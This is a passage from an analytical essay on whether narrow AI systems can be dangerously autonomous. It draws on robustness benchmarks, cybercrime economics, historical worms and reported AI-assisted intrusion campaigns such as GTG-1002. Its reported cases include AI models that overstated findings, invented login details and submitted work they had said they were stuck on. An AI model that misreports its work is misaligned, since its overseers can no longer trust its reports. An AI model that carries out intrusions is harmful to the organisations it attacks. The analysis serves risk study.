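| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | General | 57.3% | 36.7% |
| MUA-RL, 32 billion | Trained for tool use | 68.3% | 52.7% |
| LoopTool, 32 billion | Trained for tool use | 77.9% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | General | 75.4% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | General | 70.9% | 50.2% |

The small ToolRL model did almost as well as o4-mini on the original tasks but was seven points behind on the altered ones, which fits the argument. The larger MUA-RL model doesn't fit it, because it began slightly behind o4-mini and finished slightly ahead. LoopTool is the same size as MUA-RL and comes from the same family of general models, yet it lost 27 points while MUA-RL lost 16. How a specialist model was trained seems to matter at least as much as the fact that it is specialised.

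ToolRL's size could also explain its weakness. The general model with the same number of parameters did worse than ToolRL on both sets of tasks, so specialised training helped even when something went wrong. But Zhou and colleagues found that the accuracy lost to misleading labels and temporary errors didn't shrink consistently as models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Misleading labels lowered accuracy by about 40 points on average, and temporary errors lowered it by about 30.

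They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on tasks with misspellings, duplicate tools and misleading labels, but no temporary errors. When temporary errors appeared in the test, it lost 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for a model trained only on clean tasks. It also gave up less often after a failed attempt. So a specialist can learn a habit, such as trying again, that helps with problems that were absent from its training.

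Every task was a single request, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent meets one obstacle after another. The kinds of trouble also came from documented failures of real software, so developers had seen them before, though a model may not have.

### Specialists that began as generalists

All the specialised agents in these studies began as language models trained on a wide range of text. Before any specialised training, they could already follow instructions, read error messages and guess what a tool does from its description. Their most recent training was specialised, but they aren't narrow in the sense of having little ability to solve problems outside their domain.

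The studies may therefore underestimate how badly a truly narrow system would do. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments in which AI agents learn, reports that skills transfer well among mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text that language models learn from, but hardly at all from abstract logic, which is less common in that text. An agent that seems to carry a skill into a new domain may be using something it learned before it specialised.

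Comparisons can also be biased in favour of general models. A small specialist may lose to a large general model because it is small or its final training was badly designed, rather than because it is specialised. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would have to keep size and training quality the same.

Fixed programs avoid the first problem, since they inherit no general knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation published one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had recorded. That is above Astra's 62.7% on the private games with the Standard harness, but the program would have nothing to replay in a game nobody had recorded.

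Other fixed programs can search for a solution. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes one such program for a preview of the games, which allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The official test stops AI models once they have used five times as many actions as a typical person. That limit makes sense for measuring intelligence, but a system can cause harm without being efficient if its failed attempts have no consequences for it.

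*SimToolReal* (2026) compares a broadly trained controller for a robotic hand with six specialists, none of which uses a language model. The broader controller learned in simulation to move many randomly generated objects into random positions, while each specialist practised one movement with one tool. The broader controller matched the specialists on their own tools and movements, although it had never practised with them. When the movement changed, the specialists could do little more than lift the tool. They did worst with a different tool of the same type, such as a blue brush instead of a red one, while the broader controller still did well.

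This is the clearest support for premise 2 among these studies, because the specialists and the broader controller performed equally well before facing the same changes. But the broader controller can only move objects with a hand, so it is flexible within one domain, like Chollet's coffee-making robot. It gained that flexibility from varied practice. The result is therefore evidence that very narrowly trained systems handle change poorly, but not that every system without general competence does.

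### An experiment that would decide the matter

A better test would compare a generalist with a specialist that isn't built on a language model, where both do equally well on familiar versions of a job, such as processing a company's orders. People who had worked on neither system would then devise obstacles without telling either system's developers. Each job with a new obstacle would need a matching job with a familiar difficulty, the same length and the same feedback, to show whether novelty caused any extra failures.

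Some obstacles should require only knowledge of the domain, such as an order form with a new layout, and others should require outside knowledge, such as a supplier's false claim about a customs rule. The test should include two more specialists, one with unusually varied practice and one made by giving the generalist extra training in the job. Comparing the second of these with the generalist would show how specialisation affects performance when size and earlier training are the same.

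The test also needs enough obstacles. If the specialist got past 40% of them and the generalist 60%, researchers would need about 100 obstacles per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. For a gap as small as the one between ToolRL and o4-mini, they would need about 800 per system.

Even a moderate gap could matter in a long task. In the office example, 4% of interruptions were new. If the specialist handled 40% of the new ones successfully and the generalist 60%, the specialist would finish a task with 50 interruptions about 30% of the time and the generalist about 45%. With 200 interruptions, the specialist would finish roughly 0.8% of the time and the generalist 4%.

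If the generalist handled both kinds of obstacle better than even the specialist with varied practice, that would strongly support premise 2. If it did better only when an obstacle required outside knowledge, the premise would hold for work that extends into other domains, but a flexible specialist could still be dangerous within its own. If the specialist with varied practice did as well as the generalist on both kinds, premise 2 would be false for that job, and the case for worrying mainly about general systems would need another basis.

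## Can an attacker avoid the obstacles by choosing easy targets?

A novel obstacle can stop a narrow system only if the system has to get past it. A driverless taxi has to reach its passenger's destination, whatever is in the road, but a thief who doesn't care whose money he steals can give up on a difficult victim and try the next one. Such an attacker is opportunistic. If opportunistic attacks can do serious harm without improvisation, premise 3 of the argument is false, and so is premise 4, which says that avoiding obstacles can't make up for a lack of general competence.

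### Ten thousand targets

In the office example, where 4% of interruptions were new, a system that couldn't solve any new ones would get through 200 interruptions only about once in 3,500 attempts.

Suppose a system with this weakness attacks 10,000 computer networks. Most present 200 interruptions, but one in fifty is badly protected and presents only 5. The system has a 0.96⁵, or about 82%, chance of getting through 5 interruptions. The table compares the number of networks it should break into with the number for a system that solves nine in ten new interruptions.

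| | 200 easy networks | 9,800 ordinary networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves no new interruptions | 163 | 3 | 166 |
| Solves nine in ten | 196 | 4,396 | 4,592 |

The weaker system fails more than 98% of the time but still breaks into 166 networks, nearly all of them easy targets. The stronger system breaks into about 28 times as many. General competence therefore makes this attacker far more dangerous, but an attacker without it can still do harm.

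The weaker system doesn't need to know which networks are easy. It can attack all 10,000, which is worthwhile if a success is worth more than about 60 times the cost of an attempt. If it could recognise the 200 easy networks and attack only those, that threshold would fall to about 1.2 times the cost. Unlike a taxi crash, a failed break-in may use up only a fraction of a second of computer time.

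This calculation assumes that the system's attempts on different networks succeed or fail independently. An attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success, is almost certain to succeed at least once. But suppose all 10,000 networks have the same defence, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the system can get past it. If it can't, it will fail 10,000 times, so its chance of succeeding at least once is still only one in 1,000.

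Real targets are somewhere in between, since many organisations run the same software but set it up differently and patch it at different times. Shared software can also help the attacker, because a program that gets past one copy of a defence may get past all of them.

### What an attack costs

Cormac Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* examines these choices from the criminal's side. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that the whole internet can't fit the traditional picture of computer security, in which one attacker tries every possible attack against one defender, who must therefore block them all. The internet had about two billion users when he wrote, and far fewer attackers. Most people neglect most precautions yet escape regular harm, because nobody finds it worthwhile to attack them.

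Herley considers only attackers who want money. They need the average gain from an attack to exceed its average cost, counting the failures. He then divides attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, the cost of reaching 2N people is much less than twice the cost of reaching N:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Spam and self-spreading programs are scalable attacks. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims, as when a fraudster researches each person before writing to them. Herley thinks only a minority of attack types are scalable, because an attack isn't scalable if it requires any work on individual victims or any step that people can't fully automate.

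A narrow system is therefore best suited to scalable attacks, which repeat the same steps against everyone. But an attack on millions of people is hard to hide. It alerts defenders and attracts other criminals who want the same victims.

An attacker who lacks the resources to attack everyone has to choose targets. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argues that targeted attackers reach far fewer people than indiscriminate attackers do, and so need victims of above-average value. This works only if a few people have most of the value and the attacker can identify them.

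His later model puts this in terms of probability. Call a target viable if the attack would succeed and make a profit. Let d be the share of viable targets in the population and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When d is small, the attacker needs a way of picking targets that satisfies

true positive rate / false positive rate ≥ T / d

The true positive rate is the share of viable targets that the attacker picks, and the false positive rate is the share of nonviable targets that the attacker picks. If one target in 10,000 is viable (d) and one attack in 20 must succeed (T), T/d is 500, so the attacker has to find signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest.

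That is a very demanding standard. Herley compares it with mammograms, for which the ratio is about 14.5 after decades of medical effort. If an attacker could identify viable victims as well as a mammogram detects cancer, the chance that a chosen target is viable would rise only from one in 10,000 to about one in 700. The attacker must also find many viable victims to learn what they have in common.

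The rarity of viable targets makes this worse. Suppose that some set of signs gives a 90% chance of picking a viable target when one person in 100 is viable. When one in 100,000 is viable, the same signs give a chance of about 0.9%. (Herley's own figure is 0.09%, but he used an approximation that doesn't hold for probabilities as high as 90%.)

Herley's model weakens the easy-target objection because it shows that even a large number of easy targets may be of little use to an attacker if finding them takes too much effort. The objection works best when an attacker can try everyone, or can test with little effort whether a target is easy, for example by checking whether it still has its factory password.

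Breaking in may not be enough, either. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password usually needs a "money mule", someone who receives the money and sends it on in a form that banks can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, and Herley concludes that recruiting mules limits this business much more than stealing passwords does. In the example of the 10,000 networks, the bank's power to reverse payments would protect all of them, so the attacker couldn't get round it by trying more networks.

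This part of Herley's analysis is dated. Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, so the attacker doesn't have to drain a bank account. Herley mentioned it only as another possible strategy, but it is now involved in 48% of the breaches that the telecoms company Verizon analyses each year, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), although 69% of the victims didn't pay. Herley's model also leaves out attackers who want only to cause damage, and who therefore don't need to collect money.

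### Why fraudsters tell unlikely stories

Some fraudsters get the easiest victims to identify themselves. In a well-known fraud, a stranger claiming to be from Nigeria offers a share of a fortune, then asks for fees to release it. Most people recognize the story and laugh at it. Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) that fraudsters use such a familiar story to avoid false positives, meaning people who take up their time but never pay.

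Sending the first message to a million people costs a fraudster very little, but corresponding with those who reply takes hours of work for each person. As the psychologist Daniel Simons told WNYC Studios, the fraudster needs to get rid of people who might respond but wouldn't send money in the end.

Suppose a fraudster's believable message draws 1,000 replies, and 10 of those people would pay. An absurd message draws 50 replies, and 8 of those people would pay. If each correspondence takes two hours, the believable message requires 200 hours per paying victim and the absurd one 12.5. By sending the absurd message, the fraudster loses two victims but saves 1,900 hours.

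The absurd story also makes the correspondence easier. People who have already accepted it are probably less likely to ask for proof or consult a lawyer, so the fraudster needs fewer clever answers. A chatbot that would fail with almost anyone else might therefore do well with them. This is only an inference from Herley's model, which is about the fraudster's time and not the skill each conversation takes.

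If a general language model could handle the whole correspondence for a few pence, the fraudster would have less reason to filter for easy targets. An attack that used to need hours of human work for each victim would become scalable. General competence would then matter because it let the fraudster pursue the difficult targets, who are the majority, as in the second row of the table.

### An attacker who moved on

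An attacker can break into many systems by leaving difficult targets alone. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published in February by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an attacker who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic between a private network and the internet. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited flaws in the firewalls. The attacker looked for devices whose controls were reachable from the internet and protected only by a weak password.

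AWS believes the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill who wanted money. The attacker left plans, software and victims' details on a server that anyone could read, so AWS could study their methods closely. They had used commercial AI models from at least two companies to write tools and plan attacks. AWS judges that work on this scale would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

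The attacker did badly whenever a network differed from the plan. The AI models produced technically accurate instructions, but the attacker couldn't work out why an attack had failed or find another approach. The attacker recorded repeated failures in their notes, many because the victim had already fixed the flaw they were trying to use. They described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When they met strong defences, they moved on to "softer targets".

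They still did a lot of damage to their targets' security. In several organisations they copied the complete database of login details, and they tried to get into backup systems, which AWS thinks may have been preparation for ransomware. AWS doesn't say how many firewalls they tried, so nobody can work out their success rate from the report.

The campaign is good evidence that choosing easy targets can replace skill, but not that narrow AI is enough. A person was in charge, and the models were general ones that could write software, plan, and explain what to do next. The campaign also doesn't show that general models can overcome novel obstacles, since the attacker had two such models and still got stuck. A more skilled person might have got more out of the same models.

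### Fixed programs that spread widely

Two older cases come closer to testing whether a narrow system can do harm by itself. Both involved programs that weren't AI. They followed fixed instructions and couldn't learn, so they were narrower than any system the argument is about.

The SQL Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, appeared on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by the same team, reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds.

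Slammer sent copies of itself to addresses picked at random, without identifying promising victims, and almost all of these attempts failed. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses of the kind it used, so 75,000 infections amount to about one address in 57,000. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in the code that picked the addresses. Because of these mistakes, many copies could never reach large parts of the internet, but other copies covered the gaps.

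The worm caused harm by overloading networks with traffic from its copies, although it carried no instructions to damage anything. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and emergency call-takers' terminals failed in Bellevue, Washington. Many network operators began blocking the traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent the infections.

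Slammer needed no human direction after its release. Its author had supplied all the know-how in advance, which is what Chollet means by developers buying skill for a system. A defender of the argument could rightly say that the competence was human, but dangerous autonomy doesn't depend on where the know-how came from. If disrupting emergency services and air travel counts as serious, Slammer is a counterexample to premise 3.

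The Mirai botnet caused more lasting trouble but depended more on people. A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices that an attacker controls. Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, took over home routers, security cameras and video recorders by trying a short list of common or factory-set passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months. It infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, and briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November.

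Its operators used the devices to flood websites and networks with more traffic than they could handle. Antonakakis and colleagues counted over 15,000 such attacks. One hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and kept people from reaching sites including Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Bursztein, a co-author of the study, argues in his retrospective *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that the attackers were targeting gaming companies and that the famous sites were collateral damage.

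Mirai spread without human guidance, but people chose whom to attack. Its author published the code in September 2016, and rival groups then adapted it to infect other kinds of devices. One of these adaptations caused the November peak. It was also faulty, and Bursztein says it accidentally knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline, although the man responsible only wanted to control them quietly. That failure harmed more households than a successful infection would have.

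Mirai is therefore evidence that a fixed program can gather a huge number of easy victims, but not that it could have run the whole campaign. If its operators had disappeared, the infected devices would have kept looking for new victims, but nobody would have told them which websites to attack.

### Are easy targets running out?

A defender of the argument can reply that these successes depended on careless victims. If organisations repair flaws and replace weak passwords, an attacker that can't improvise will have fewer and fewer easy targets. In the example of the 10,000 networks, reducing the easy ones from one in 50 to one in 500 would cut the expected break-ins from 166 to about 19.

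Based on Herley's model, the effect would probably be even larger for attackers who have to choose their victims. As viable targets become rarer, these attackers have to be more selective, so they attack a smaller share of the viable targets that remain. An attacker who can try everyone at almost no cost is harder to discourage, because if viable targets become ten times rarer, ten times as many attempts would make up for the loss. Moore and colleagues noted that criminals used to see little point in worms that could infect only 20,000 machines on the whole internet. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect that many in under an hour.

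Mirai's decline gives the defender some support. The number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Antonakakis and colleagues think Deutsche Telekom's repairs explain much of the drop after the peak, and that some other network operators probably acted too. Infections at one Colombian operator fell by 98.5%.

But recent figures don't show easy targets disappearing in general. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of data breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, making this the most common way in for the first time in the annual report's 19 years. Another 13% began with the misuse of login details, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from the year to October 2025.

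The 31% includes previously unknown flaws as well as old ones, so it doesn't measure how much harm comes from neglected repairs. Verizon's repair figures are more useful here. They cover flaws that attackers are known to be using, as listed by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Organisations had completely repaired only 26% of these, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full repair had risen from 32 days to 43, Help Net Security reports. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, which makes it harder to decide what to repair first.

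Attackers who use AI also seem to rely mostly on familiar methods. Verizon and Anthropic studied how criminals had misused Anthropic's models, and TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. One would expect this if old methods still worked well enough against plenty of targets.

None of these figures shows that an entire attack can go ahead without improvisation. They describe how attackers got in or which techniques they used, but a person may still have had to solve several new problems afterwards. They also count every breach equally, regardless of the harm done, so a thousand stolen mailing lists would count for more than one attack that closed a hospital.

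AI could increase or decrease the number of easy targets. Verizon expects AI to find more flaws, which will add to the backlog, but the same tools can help defenders write and test repairs. Verizon's data predate the models of 2026 and so can't show which effect is now larger.

### What easy targets are worth

The more serious reply is that easy targets tend to be unimportant. Organisations that hold dangerous materials or run essential services have reason to spend more on security, and an attacker who skips difficult targets will leave them alone. An attacker may have to get into one of a few well-defended places to do the worst kinds of harm.

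If few targets would give an attacker what they need, a system that can't solve new problems can't make up for its failures by trying elsewhere, which strongly supports the argument. Suppose there are only 20 such networks, and each presents 200 interruptions. A system that can't solve any new interruptions has about a 0.6% chance of getting into at least one network. A system that solves nine in ten of the new ones is almost certain to get into at least one, if its chances at each network are independent.

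An important organisation may still have an easy way in through someone else. Nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's data involved a third party, such as a supplier, so an attacker who can't defeat a company's own defences may be able to get in through a careless contractor. Attackers can also sometimes harm a strong target without breaking into it. Mirai's operators used the combined traffic of hijacked household devices to drive a well-known security journalist's website offline, and Akamai, the company protecting the site, had to withdraw its help. But overloading a website doesn't give the attacker control of it or of anything stored there.

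Evidence from Anthropic fits the idea that harder targets call for more capable systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious activity over a year. Most of these users sought help with preparation, such as writing malicious software. Only 6.5% used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, where an attacker has to respond to what they find. Those accounts had higher average risk scores than the others on Anthropic's own scale. One group had an AI agent running on Claude, a general model, carry out most stages of its attacks, and the group got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

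The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the increase. The study can't show whether a specialised system would have managed the same work, because every account in it used a general one.

A defender of premise 3 can also grant that easy targets allow wide disruption but deny that this is a catastrophe. Slammer and Mirai cut people off from services temporarily. Neither caused anything like the permanent disempowerment that concerns Carlsmith, so neither is a counterexample to the premise if only harm on that scale counts as serious. But a government that worries about cancelled flights and failing emergency lines still has reason to worry about narrow systems.

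Past cases also don't set an upper limit on what simple programs can do. Moore and colleagues thought Slammer's effects would probably have been far worse if it had carried a destructive payload or attacked more widely used software. Whether such damage became permanent would depend on how quickly people could restore what they had lost and whether the attack could continue once they began to respond.

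## Can people, software and other models supply what a narrow system lacks?

A system that can't avoid an obstacle may still get past it with help, although premise 4 of the argument is that help can't make up for a lack of general competence.

Suppose a company uses a narrow program to order paper from a wholesaler's website. The program logs in, types a code the wholesaler emails, fills a basket and pays. Then the wholesaler stops sending codes and asks instead for a copy of the company's registration certificate, which nobody prepared the program to handle. The program could get help from a person, from a scaffold that tries again or switches tools, or from other programs and models.

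### A person who steps in

An office worker could read the notice, find the certificate and upload it in a few minutes. She also has the authority to act for the company, which no amount of competence would give the program. A very capable program might understand the notice perfectly and still have to ask her permission.

The program has to ask for help at the right moment, as Waymo's taxis do when they send a question to remote staff. If the program mistakes the new web page for the old one, it may not ask, and may instead keep looking for an emailed code or report that it has placed an order when it hasn't.

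In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how well four leading models of early 2026 judged when to ask for help. They took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing a necessary fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The models usually had to start work before they could discover a gap. They could then ask a simulated colleague who had the missing information.

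With complete information, the models succeeded on 75–89% of tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, they succeeded on only 4–24%, even with three attempts at each task. OpenAI's models rarely asked questions and instead worked from wrong assumptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was better at detecting that something was missing, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

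All four were general models, so general competence doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to ask. Developers can also train this judgement separately. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised irrelevant ones, and it then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Practice on databases also improved its questions about programming. But this model had started as a general one too, so the experiment doesn't show that a narrow program could learn the same thing. The researchers also kept only tasks that were almost impossible without asking, so their results don't show how often real work requires asking.

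### Trying again and switching tools

A scaffold can deal with some obstacles without asking anyone. If the wholesaler's website is briefly down, the program can wait and try again. But trying again won't produce a registration certificate, and several failed logins may lock the account.

Switching to another route is more promising. The wholesaler's phone app may still accept emailed codes, or the program may be able to buy the same paper elsewhere. The program only has to detect that no confirmation arrived and move to the next route on its list, without understanding why the website refused the order.

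Say the program can use four wholesalers, and each has a 10% chance of introducing an unfamiliar check in a given month. If they do so independently, all four will block the program in the same month only once in 10,000 months on average. But if a new regulation requires every wholesaler to see a certificate, all four will block it at once. A list of alternatives can therefore replace general competence when the alternatives fail for separate reasons, but not when the same obstacle affects all of them.

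The rule "if one route fails, try another" is a partial counterexample to premise 4. The developers wrote it for familiar faults, but it also gets the program past some obstacles they did not foresee.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that many systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text, can together provide broad capability. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". He was responding to a common assumption that superintelligent AI would be a single agent pursuing its own goals.

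Drexler bases much of his case on how people organise work. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These fields have little to do with one another, so different people can learn and apply them in parallel. The managers who coordinate the work need only a small part of what each specialist knows. Drexler expects AI systems to divide labour for the same reasons. He points to a translation system in which one component sent sentence fragments to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks. The networks developed their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them.

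He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor. A broader service is a larger tile, and a gap between tiles is a set of tasks that no service can do yet. To find the right service, a computer could describe tasks and services as vectors (lists of numbers) and compare their directions:

similarity = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

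Here t is the vector for the task and v is the vector for a service. The result is 1 if the two point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Online shops already search for products by comparing vectors, and Drexler reports that Alibaba does so across billions of items and customers.

In the paper-buying example, one service could read the wholesaler's notice, another could find the certificate in the company's files, and a third could upload it, even though none of them could solve the whole problem. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give a similar example about a financial report. One agent gathers company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses trends, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. They call such a group a "patchwork AGI" if its members together can do everything people routinely do, even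 though no single member can.

### Recognising and assigning a new obstacle

Unforeseen obstacles are a problem for all such groups. Before a specialist can help, something has to notice that the situation is new, describe it well enough to show what kind of help is needed, and choose or create a service to provide it.

It is hard to notice that no service fits, because a search for the most similar one always finds something. The wholesaler's new page still says "verify your account", so the closest match may be the service that types in emailed codes. The group can refuse matches below some level of similarity, but a harmless redesign may look less familiar than a small change in wording that alters what the wholesaler requires. Similarly, the software in Cruise's taxi mistook an unfamiliar crash for an ordinary side impact.

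*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a weaker model that keeps estimating its own chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. In a simple version of this rule, the weaker model hands over if

p < q − c/V

where p is its own chance of success, q is the stronger model's chance, c is the cost of handing over, and V is the value of completing the task. If the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time and handing over costs a tenth of the task's value, the weaker model should hand over whenever its own chance is below 80%.

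According to the paper, the method depends on calibration, meaning that the model should succeed at about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns an 80% chance of success. If the paper-buying program estimates a 95% chance of success on a page where its true chance is 5%, it will not hand the task over. Estimates are probably least reliable in situations unlike any the system has met, which is when it most needs help.

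How the problem is described matters just as much. "The code didn't arrive" would send it to a service that checks email, while "the wholesaler wants proof that the company exists" would send it to one that searches company files. To write the second, better description, a system has to work out what the notice is for, which a narrow system may not be able to do.

Adding specialists can also make the final choice harder. *OrchSLM* (2026), a study of how to combine small language models, observes that another model may raise the chance that at least one model is right while adding wrong answers that make the right one harder to identify. If five models each have an independent 30% chance of being right, at least one will be right 83% of the time, but a coordinator that picks among their answers at random will be right only 30% of the time.

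Drexler argues that gaps can be filled because developing new services can itself be an automated service. When no specialist in the group can do a task, the group passes it to a system that trains a new one. This system can cover a very wide range of tasks, but it is slow and expensive the first time it handles each one, because training takes data and computing power. He also imagines even broader systems for AI research, which would look for new designs and training methods. In 2019, he expected people to keep defining the new areas to search "for some time to come".

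This works best for an obstacle that will come up again and can wait. If thousands of companies have to show certificates, one of them can pay to develop a certificate service and the rest can use it. It works less well for a one-off obstacle with a deadline. The wholesaler may also lock the account after five failed attempts, which gives the new service very few attempts to learn from.

Drexler's answer also explains how a service could be created better than it explains how the need for one would be noticed. He could reply that noticing is one more service, and his list of tasks for advanced AI includes interpreting requests and asking for clarification. But a service that could recognise and describe almost any new obstacle would already have much of what "general competence" means. He wouldn't regard this as a defeat, since he says that integrated services that can keep expanding "constitute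 general artificial intelligence", but he denies that it has to belong to a single agent.

### Borrowing a general model

Developers can fill the gaps more easily by letting the specialists call a general model. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to coordinate other software. At each step it could search the web, run code, use a specialised maths or coding model, or call a large general model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.

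The small coordinator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult questions from many subjects, while GPT-5, a large model, scored 35.1%. It also beat GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software functions, at about 30% of the cost, but it called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps on that test. Good coordination clearly helped, since the system did better than an agent that used GPT-5 for every step, but the experiment doesn't show that small models could have managed without a general one.

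More recent work follows the same pattern. *SciOrch* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter coordinator for scientific questions that chooses among 16 commercial models.

The paper-buying program could be even simpler. Whenever an order failed, it could send a picture of the page to a general model and follow the model's instructions. The program would still be narrow, but the system as a whole would still be general, because it would have all of the model's ability to work things out.

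Where the general model runs still matters for safety. A company that provides the model over the internet can look for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't do this if the user has a copy on their own computers.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

A 2025 spying operation combined human operators, a scaffold and a general model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

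Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. They stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter public account. In one example from the full report, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

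The AI often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported having login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. People therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The errors also show why it is so difficult for a system to detect that it needs help, since nothing prompts it to request help when it has mistaken a failure for a success.

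People had also built the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, but said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

Outside experts criticised Anthropic for publishing too little evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained none of the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attacker, and that the attackers' methods were familiar and existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often people had intervened,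 or which tasks standard software could have done equally well. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" and doubted that the AI had done 90% of the work.

The disputed percentage limits how much one person can do with the AI's help. If people have to do a share h of the work, they can get at most 1/h times as much done as they could alone. A share of 10% allows ten times as much, which fits Klein's estimate of a ten-person team, while 20% allows five times as much and 50% only twice as much.

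Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. These measures could exaggerate the AI's contribution, since software can send thousands of routine requests while a person makes one difficult judgement. But even critics who doubted the figure were concerned. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University told Live Science that readily available AI tools had made spying easier, whether or not Anthropic had overstated their autonomy.

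GTG-1002 shows that people can make up for some of an AI system's unreliability and let it do damage it might not manage alone. It doesn't show what a narrow system would do with the same help, because Claude is a general model. How much people can make up for also depends on their skill. The attacker who broke into hundreds of firewalls, for example, couldn't work out what to do when an attack failed.

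### A general model or a general arrangement?

According to the argument, a dangerously autonomous system must be generally competent. Whether that is true depends on whether "system" means a single model or everything that works together to produce the result.

| Arrangement | Does it need a general model? | What deals with a new obstacle? | Is the whole arrangement general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow program with a scaffold | No | Another route, if one works | No |
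| Narrow program with a human operator | No | The person | Yes, as far as the person's skill allows |
| Specialists that call a general model | Yes | The general model | Yes |
| Specialists and a service that develops new ones | Not in principle | An existing or new specialist | Yes, if it can recognise and describe most obstacles |

If "system" means the model alone, premise 4 is false, because a skilled operator can get a narrow program past an obstacle that would otherwise stop it. The premise is more plausible if "system" also includes the people, software and other models working with the model, because something in it still has to work out a response when every familiar method fails. But this version gives no grounds for ignoring narrow models, since anyone can combine one with a person or a general model.

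An attack that a human operator directs isn't autonomous. Attacks like GTG-1002, which people directed at the main decision points, therefore don't refute the claim that narrow systems can't be dangerously autonomous. But the organisations attacked still lost their data, and a government that wants to prevent such attacks has to consider what narrow systems can do with people as well as alone.

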